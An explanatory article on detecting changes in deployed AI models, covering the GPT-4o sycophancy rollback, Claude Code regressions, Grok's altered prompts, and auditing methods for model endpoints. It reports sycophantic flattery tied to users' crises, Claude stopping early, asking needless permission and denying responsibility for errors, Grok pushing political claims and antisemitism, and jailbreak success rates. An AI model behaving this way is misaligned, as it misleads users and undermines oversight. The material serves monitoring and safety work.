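OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small training adjustments separately, combine the promising ones and test the result. The model first learns from examples of ideal replies. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reward correct or safe answers, and others reward answers that users like. The model's final behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

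The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example, suppose that a frank reply scores 10 points more than a flattering one under the old rewards, and that three changes each reduce this lead by 4 points. An engineer who tests any one change alone still finds frank replies ahead by 6 points. With all three in place, flattering replies lead by 2 points, and training begins to push the model towards flattery.

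OpenAI has not published the real weights, so outsiders can't check this explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside the company similarly concluded that the training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes an OpenAI model designer who wrote that the update had launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects".

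### What the checks showed

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, and most of the results were good.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
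| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions from talking to the model | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Sycophancy test | Flattery and unwarranted agreement | Not part of the release process |

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning from hands-on testing was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of that team said the new version, known internally as HH, had felt off. In both accounts, OpenAI released it because of its good test results.

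OpenAI had already stated in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was developing one too but had not yet made it part of its release process. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the company had not run the right tests and so didn't know that the model was behaving contrary to OpenAI's goals.

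Without a test for sycophancy, no control chart could have raised an alarm about it before release, however well its limits were set. The only warning came from testers' impressions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, the independent developer Willison (2025) says the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule those impressions. The criticism is fair, but OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so the false-alarm rate of this kind of check is unknown.

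### Why the A/B test misled OpenAI

In an A/B test, the provider gives a new version to a randomly chosen group of users while others keep the old one. A school holiday or a news story shifts the baseline for both groups alike, so any difference beyond chance must come from the new version. For a planned update, an A/B test is one of the strongest signals a provider can get, if it measures the right thing.

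OpenAI measured approval and usage, and users liked being flattered, so the fault looked like an improvement. A CUSUM set to detect a drop in thumbs-up ratings would probably have stayed near zero. The test was also not independent of the training, because OpenAI trained the model partly to earn good ratings and then used ratings to help judge it.

A larger test would not have solved this, because more data reduces chance variation but not bias in the measurement. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulates systems that decide whether to adopt updates using a biased evaluation. With a bias of 0.25 in favour of the updates, systems using a naive rule adopted harmful updates in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. The result was the same with samples of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000. With a bias of 0.10, systems using the naive rule adopted no harmful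 updates.

How often users return is ambiguous for another reason. In a joint study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. A rise in daily use therefore can't count as evidence that an update is good for people, although the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused the problems.

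The same A/B test could have caught the fault if OpenAI had also graded the replies for sycophancy. If the update had raised the share of sycophantic replies from 5% to 10%, grading about 430 replies from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Those 860 gradings would cost less than two dollars at the price Li reports for a strong automated grader. Defining sycophancy well enough for the grader to recognize it is the hard part.

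Even then, a short test could miss slow effects such as emotional dependence. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### A quick reversal, after the public noticed

OpenAI responded quickly by most standards, releasing a partial fix about two days after the rollout ended and restoring the previous version soon afterwards. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, called the rollback quick, and Willison compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI argues that tests can't predict every subtle change in tone, so some problems will always appear first in real-world use.

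The public did much of the detecting. CNN (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew the update after users had shared screenshots and anecdotes. OpenAI was monitoring the update too, but its signals included those users' feedback, and it has not said whether any internal measurement would have detected the problem without them. The flattery was also unusually easy to notice, and users might not have shared screenshots of a model that agreed with them more subtly.

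Earlier signs had appeared in March 2025, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received an influx of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress.

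OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In a post quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, Altman applied the criticism to "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". If OpenAI compared HH only with GG, any sycophancy the two versions shared would not have appeared as a change, the same weakness as in a chart with a moving baseline.

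Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases were not limited to the four days when HH was deployed, and they do not show how much any one version contributed to the crises.

#### What outsiders could measure

Few independent measurements of the update exist. A good before-and-after test would have asked the model the same questions, many times each, before 24 April, during the following weekend and after the rollback. The published tests were less systematic. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it replied that there was no evidence that she was literally a god. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) presented a sycophancy test that Thacker built with a friend. Some of its prompts invite the model to accept a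 pseudoscientific claim or a paranoid belief. It was published on 30 April, after HH had been removed from ChatGPT.

Nobody outside OpenAI can easily fill the gap now. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that the newest dated version of GPT-4o on OpenAI's endpoint is from November 2024 and that the company removed the undated "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026.

Users' own comparisons are a weak way to detect that a model has changed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (a 2026 study of users' reports) describes people who compared different releases, asked rival chatbots the same question or pretended to be someone else. One of them believed the April release of GPT-4o had stayed objective.

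The closest thing to an outside control chart tracked users rather than the model. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using the chatbot for therapy and about emotional attachment to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o's launch. The researchers then replayed the data through a sequential test that raises an alert when a topic becomes clearly more common than before. With the probability of a false alert held to 10%, the earliest alert about therapy came on 29 October 2024, six months before the rollback.

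That alert concerned a change in how people used ChatGPT, so it could not have shown that the model flattered them. Dai and colleagues also chose the therapy topic in hindsight. When they used topic definitions learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, no alert came, while a topic for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have triggered one at about the same time as the therapy topic. Another alert, for a general shift in what people were discussing, came on 18 April 2025, six days before the rollout of the sycophantic update began. An observer might have wrongly linked it to the update.

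### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on testers' impressions even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In July 2025, Georgetown Law objected that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification. Georgetown also asked what score an update needed for release and who had approved this one.

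OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages designed to resemble real use fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, its successor in ChatGPT. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, which it had not done in April. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If OpenAI used the same grader for testing, the model may have learned to satisfy the grader in ways that overstate the improvement.

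Users' preferences still conflicted with efforts to reduce sycophancy. Many found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it warmer. The company said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a notice that a user quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year-end.

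That month OpenAI also introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of a million messages would contain only about 100 such messages. Experts judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o on a selected set of difficult conversations.

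For GPT-5.4, a later model, OpenAI published estimates of how often replies would break its rules in real use. It warned that traffic changes over time and is hard to reproduce, but said earlier research had correctly predicted whether very large increases would occur. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results than the previous model's on emotional reliance for users under 18. The test uses deliberately difficult cases, so its scores do not measure how common the problem is.

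Independent tests in 2026 still found sycophancy across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, with and without a system prompt that told them to put accuracy first. The prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight but made them colder. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on the tests for coldness rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, so a provider that uses an emergency prompt against flattery, as OpenAI did in April 2025, also needs to measure coldness. Sycophancy failure rates varied by 3 to 5 percentage points when the same test was repeated, so a difference that size between two versions would not be good evidence that the model had changed.

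## Changes to prompts and product code: Claude and Grok

OpenAI's April 2025 update put new weights into ChatGPT, but a product's behaviour can also change while the model's weights stay the same. In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, a program in which its Claude models read, edit and run a programmer's code. Programmers complained for weeks that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to a default setting, a bug and two sentences in the system prompt, none of which involved retraining a model.

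### Three faults in Claude Code

| Change | Released | Reversed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Claude writes out reasoning before it answers, and an effort setting controls how much. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box. Most users kept the new default, and many then found Claude Code less intelligent. After users said they would rather wait for better answers, Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

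The second change was meant to reduce computing. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, where the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working with almost no record of why it had done anything, and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and staff needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

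Anthropic added the word limit when it launched Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

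A drop that small is hard to detect. If a change lowers a model's success rate on test tasks from 70% to 67%, testers need about 3,800 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces that number, but a test with a few hundred attempts would usually still miss the drop.

### Complaints that looked like normal variation

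Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, soon after the first change. At first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problem. Many staff were using a different build from the public. The three changes also affected different groups of users at different times, so users did not all describe the same fault.

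How serious the problem looked depended on how a person used Claude Code. Anthropic called the idle sessions a corner case. But in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he prompted Claude more in such sessions than in new ones.

Outside measurements disagreed too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites the chief executive of a security firm, who said the firm had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan also cites tests by another firm, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode's results show almost no change, but they compare different models and may not have involved Claude Code. Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing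 power, but Anthropic denies degrading its models on purpose.

### What Laurenzo's session logs showed

The most detailed outside evidence appeared in early April, when Stella Laurenzo filed a complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub. She is senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. Her collaborator Ben Vanik supplied the data, and Claude itself wrote the analysis. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April.

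The analysis's most useful measure is the number of files Claude read per edit, which fell from 6.6 in the first two weeks to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early, asking for needless permission or denying responsibility for errors was triggered 173 times in the 17 days from 8 March, and never before that. The estimated median length of Claude's reasoning had also fallen from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. The program hid the reasoning from early March, but each block still carried a signature whose length correlated closely with the amount of text.

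The analysis linked the decline to Claude Code hiding the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, disputed this on the programmers' forum Hacker News (as bcherny). He said the change affected only the display, not the amount of reasoning, and that Claude may have mistaken hidden reasoning in the logs for missing reasoning. He accepted that two other changes would have affected how much Claude reasoned: the lower default effort and "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason at each turn and became the default for Opus 4.6 on 9 February.

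Later, after reading five transcripts from another user who had set effort to high, bcherny reported that the turns where Claude had invented facts contained no reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was responsible, but Anthropic's postmortem two weeks later did not list it as a cause. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post that had at first backed this explanation, concluded that the measurements of Claude's behaviour had held up better than the theories about what caused it.

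The weekly figures partly support that view. The ratio of reads to edits had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes in the postmortem, so those changes can't explain most of the fall. Adaptive thinking fits the timing better, but the ratio had also dropped from 21.8 in the first week of the data to 6.3 in the second, before adaptive thinking became the default. The percentages imply a baseline of only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the March period. In early March Vanik also went from at most three sessions at a time to ten or more, spread over ten projects, which could have changed how Claude worked even if the product had stayed the same. The script's record has a similar weakness. He added its phrases in response to failures he had seen, so its earlier count of zero may be partly because nobody was looking for them.

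One of the analysis's alarms looks false. The analysis cited wide variation in the amount of reasoning by time of day as a sign of rationing. The longest hourly median was 8.8 times the shortest, up from 2.6 times before. But without two early-morning hours that had only 13 and 50 blocks of reasoning, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before.

### The server bugs of August 2025

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had a similar episode caused by faults in the systems that run its models. Its report *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. Starting on 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

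The other two bugs began on 25 and 26 August and affected servers that use Google's AI chips. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes discarded the most probable next word as the model wrote. A workaround had hidden that fault since December 2024, until engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause.

Users had begun complaining in early August. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the drop in quality, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no system for matching them with recent server changes, and nobody immediately connected them with the change in load balancing. Anthropic first described the bugs on 9 September, five weeks after the first one began,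 in a status page post titled *Model output quality* (2025). It had corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September.

Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service, but the faults of 2026 still reached users. Tests on the live servers could have caught these faults only by running through Claude Code, with its own prompt and settings, and reproducing a session that had been idle for an hour.

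### How dilution delays an alarm

Both episodes involved faults that reached only part of the traffic. If a fault changes the bad rate by some amount in a fraction f of replies, the overall rate moves by only f times that amount, while the chance variation stays about the same. For small changes, the evidence that each reply provides is proportional to the square of the shift:

evidence per reply ≈ (f × shift)² / (2 × variance)

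A CUSUM's delay is roughly inversely proportional to this evidence, so it scales as 1/f². At f = 16%, the delay is about 39 times as long as at f = 100% (1/0.16² ≈ 39).

In the earlier example with 400 graded replies a day, a doubling of the bad rate from 1% to 2% takes about 4.4 days to detect if it affects all replies. If it affects 16% of replies, the overall rate rises only to 1.16%, and detection takes about 140 days. That is 32 times as long, rather than the 39 times given by the approximation, which is less accurate for a change as large as a doubling. At 0.8% of replies, the share that the routing bug first affected, detection would take about 146 years. Grading 400,000 replies a day would cut this to 53 days and cost about $620 a day at the price Li gives for a strong grader.

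Individual users can notice such a fault much sooner than it shows up in the provider's average. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too. For that user, f was close to 1. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, but on Amazon's cloud service the bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected fewer than one in 250,000. Someone testing Claude through Google's cloud would almost certainly have found nothing wrong, and that result would have been accurate for that service.

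### Splitting the data and staging the release

A provider can reduce dilution by keeping a separate chart for each combination of product, model version and server type. With four products, three versions and three server types, this takes 36 charts. If a fault affects all of one group that receives 16% of traffic, that group's chart shows the full doubling, although it gets only 64 of the 400 graded replies. The detection delay then grows as 1/f instead of 1/f², where f is the share of traffic affected.

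Using 36 charts produces more false alarms, up to one every 28 days in total. Raising each chart's limit by ln(36), or about 3.6, reduces this to at most one every 1,000 days but lengthens each chart's detection delay by about half. Even with the longer delay, splitting is still far better than using a single chart.

| Method | Replies graded per day | Approximate days to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
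| One chart for all traffic | 400 | 140 |
| 36 charts sharing one sample | 400 | 42 |
| 36 charts with 400 replies each | 14,400 | 7 |

The last option costs about $22 a day in grading. Sharing one sample works badly for small groups, because a group with 1% of the traffic would get four graded replies a day and take almost two years to collect enough. Sampling small groups more heavily than their share of traffic works better.

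Splitting the data also works only if one of the splits separates the data affected by the fault from the rest. Splitting by product, version or server would not have isolated the idle sessions in Claude Code. Anthropic would have had to record how long each session had been idle and think to split by it. Each extra split catches another kind of fault but multiplies the number of charts.

When a change is planned, the provider already knows which replies to compare. In a staged rollout, it gives the change to a small share of users first and compares them with everyone else, as in an A/B test. About 2,300 graded replies from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1% to 2%, again with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A small first group doesn't dilute the effect, as long as it includes enough of the affected replies. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts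 for any change that might reduce intelligence, along with "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before reaching more users. The soak period has to be long enough for the fault to appear, and the reasoning bug appeared only after a break of at least an hour in a user's session. The comparison also has to measure the relevant behavior, which OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did not.

A staged rollout makes a change harder for outsiders to detect, because they don't know which users have it. In Vanik's logs, the share of reasoning that was hidden rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 25% on the 7th, 58% on the 8th and 100% by the 12th. A display change like this is easy to see at any stage, but a subtle change in behaviour introduced at that pace would look like a slow drift, and a chart with a moving baseline could hide part of it.

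### From quality to risk

The Claude cases concern quality. Neither postmortem reports that Claude became more willing or able to do harm, and less reasoning would, if anything, tend to make it less capable. But harmful replies can be diluted among other replies just as poor ones can, and detecting them also requires testing the whole product. The 2026 faults did not affect Anthropic's endpoint for developers, so safety tests run there would have given the same results throughout, regardless of changes in Claude Code.

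Some of the symptoms would matter for safety in an autonomous agent, because an agent that edits files it hasn't read, or has lost its reasons for an earlier action, can do damage even if the user means no harm. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user who points out that people notice a drop in quality while working with the tool, but in automated work it can stay hidden until several tasks later.

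Relying on user complaints is the part of this case that applies least well to detecting changes in risk. Anthropic credits users with enabling it to find and fix the 2026 faults, but those users had a reason to complain because they were paying for a tool that had become worse. Someone who finds that a chatbot now helps with an attack has no such reason. A provider that waits for complaints may hear about a loss of quality within days and never hear about a weakened safeguard.

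### Grok's altered instructions

Three times in 2025, altered instructions changed what Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, said about politics. Grok replies publicly on the social network X to anyone who tags it, so a change in its propensities can be visible to everyone.

In February, an instruction in Grok's system prompt briefly made it ignore sources that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found the instruction by reading Grok's displayed reasoning. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). xAI removed the instruction.

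The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI later said that someone had modified the prompt without authorization, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that Grok answered dozens of posts that day with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. One of the posts had asked about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the remarks stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them, but that xAI took more than a day to explain.

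The change in Grok was obvious without a control chart. If an unaltered Grok brought up South African politics in an unrelated answer once in a million replies, the chance of finding two such answers among a thousand would be about one in two million. An instruction that made Grok slightly more sympathetic to one side, and only when someone asked about politics, would have been much harder to detect. Around that time, Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change caused this.

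xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, adding checks before employees could alter them, and setting up a team to watch around the clock for incidents that its automated systems missed. Publishing the prompts gave outsiders a much faster test than sampling replies, because they could compare two versions of the text and see exactly what had changed.

In early July, Grok began to post antisemitic replies, some of them praising Hitler, and readers found a new line in the published prompt instructing it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted the line and took down posts, but a few days later it attributed the replies mainly to a software update made late on 7 July. It said the update had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the post that Grok was answering. The update was in code that ran before the prompt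 reached the model, so comparing published prompts would not necessarily reveal it.

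## Outside auditors watching model endpoints

Anyone could read Grok's published prompts, but not the faulty code that ran before them. An outside auditor of a closed model usually has even less to work with, only a customer account and the endpoint's responses. Researchers have still found several ways to detect from those responses that the model has changed, and the cheapest costs cents per year, but it is much harder to tell whether the change raised the risk.

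### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions at the same time, so the researchers knew that the models had changed and were measuring how. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

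An earlier version of the paper reported a much larger drop in accuracy on the prime number questions, and Gizmodo wrote that GPT-4 now answered correctly only 2.4% of the time. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made the model worse to save money, and took the study as proof.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a widely read reply, argued that the study had confused capability with behaviour. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". On this account, neither version could do the task, and the update had only changed the model's default answer.

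The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites. A model that always guesses "prime" would score 50% on that set, and the March version scored 84%, so it was not doing that. The two results are compatible because the critics had removed every composite with a factor below 30. Most random composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version may have classified those correctly while failing on the harder ones.

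The result for code depended on formatting. The June version put quotation marks around its programs for display, and the marks stopped the programs from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The formatting change could break a customer's software, but GPT-4 had become better at writing these programs.

The same study also tested risk more directly, by asking GPT-4 100 sensitive questions that it was not supposed to answer. It answered 21 in March and 5 in June. With a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, it answered 78 in March and 31 in June. The update that headlines described as a decline therefore also strengthened GPT-4's safeguards, at least against these questions and this jailbreak.

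### Comparing whole replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares an endpoint's replies with replies from a trusted reference and tests whether both could come from the same distribution. The method doesn't require scoring answers as right or wrong. The reference can be a downloaded copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

The auditor picks about 25 prompts, such as scraps of Wikipedia articles to continue, and collects ten replies to each from both sources. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which the two have the same token or character. The distance between the two sources is then

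distance = average match within the reference + average match within the endpoint − 2 × average match between the two

This quantity is the maximum mean discrepancy, with similarity measured by the number of positions at which two replies match. Suppose two replies from the reference match at 12 positions on average, as do two replies from the endpoint, but a reference reply and an endpoint reply match at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the two sources were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero.

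The auditor pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, repeating the split many times to see how large a distance chance can produce. If only 1% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the result is significant at the 1% level. In simulations with ten replies per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power, or chance of detecting an alteration, was 77.4%. The alterations included quantization and hidden watermarks in the text. The test also usually detected fine-tuning, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

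In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost at most a dollar. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a common lower-precision version. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, and the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.

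A large distance does not necessarily mean a large loss of quality. On a coding test, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart because they gave different wrong answers.

Other researchers have found the test less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Two copies of the same model could also appear very different because they ran on different software, which would cause false alarms. Gao and colleagues themselves found quantization harder to detect when they could compare only characters instead of tokens, as is often the case with a commercial endpoint. Swapping in a different model was much easier to detect. The test caught every swap except some between members of the Llama family, where it succeeded about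 three times in four.

An auditor with a local copy of the model can use other tests. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that collects a single reply to each prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from the copy, then checks whether the endpoint's replies are spread evenly across the copy's range from likely to unlikely. An auditor of a closed model has no such copy and can only compare the endpoint's current replies with its earlier ones.

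### Tracking the probability of a single token

Comparing whole replies every hour is expensive. The volunteer project DailyBench ran five models through a benchmark four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cuts the cost by using the log probabilities that some endpoints return with their text.

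A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. Some endpoints report the highest of these probabilities as logarithms, so that 50% becomes −0.69. The auditor sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These values vary slightly even if the model hasn't changed, because the server processes each request in a batch with other people's and may use different chips each time. The auditor therefore repeats the request, say ten times before the suspected change and ten times after it, and averages the values for each token.

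| Token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40 | −0.55 | 0.15 |
| B | −1.60 | −1.35 | 0.25 |
| C | −2.90 | −2.95 | 0.05 |

In this invented example, the mean difference is 0.15. A permutation test then repeatedly shuffles the 20 replies into two random groups of ten and recalculates the mean difference. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.15, a difference that large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. When a token is missing from one reply's list, the auditor uses the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.

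A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because retraining usually alters all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its probabilities on almost any input. In tests, prompts of up to 33 tokens were only about one percentage point better.

#### The TinyChange benchmark

To compare methods, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model, some with barely detectable changes. They applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, producing 290 variants. Some were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, some had a fraction of their weights removed, and some had random noise added.

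The score is the AUC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen altered model as more changed than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | What the auditor collects | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
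| Model equality testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The yearly costs are based on one reply to each prompt every hour at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each comparison in the benchmark used two samples of ten replies per prompt, so an auditor who spends $0.14 a year needs ten hours to collect a new sample.

Log-probability tracking performs only slightly better than the algebra test, and the margins of error overlap. Its larger advantages are that it costs less and detects very small changes. It reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra test needed a loss of one in 16 and model equality testing one in two.

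All three methods did poorly on LoRA fine-tuning, a popular technique that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. After 256 steps on the smallest model, LoRA had moved the weights about 250 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. However, the benchmark used the same very low learning rate for both, while people who use LoRA usually choose a much higher one. Their changes would probably be easier to detect, but TinyChange did not test this.

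### Prompts on which two answers tie

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues requested them from the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative that needs only the text of the reply and relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable.

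The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The model scores every candidate for the next token, divides the scores by the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. A low temperature therefore magnifies small differences between scores, and near zero the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token.

The output on an ordinary prompt is useless for detecting small changes. The leading token is well ahead and stays ahead after a slight retraining, so the reply stays the same. But if two tokens are tied, the model picks each half the time, and even a tiny shift in the scores breaks the tie, so one token then appears almost every time.

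The paper expresses this as a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how well the best possible test can do. Its square equals the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, divided by the temperature squared. With only two tokens in contention it becomes

SNR² = p(1 − p) × d² / τ²

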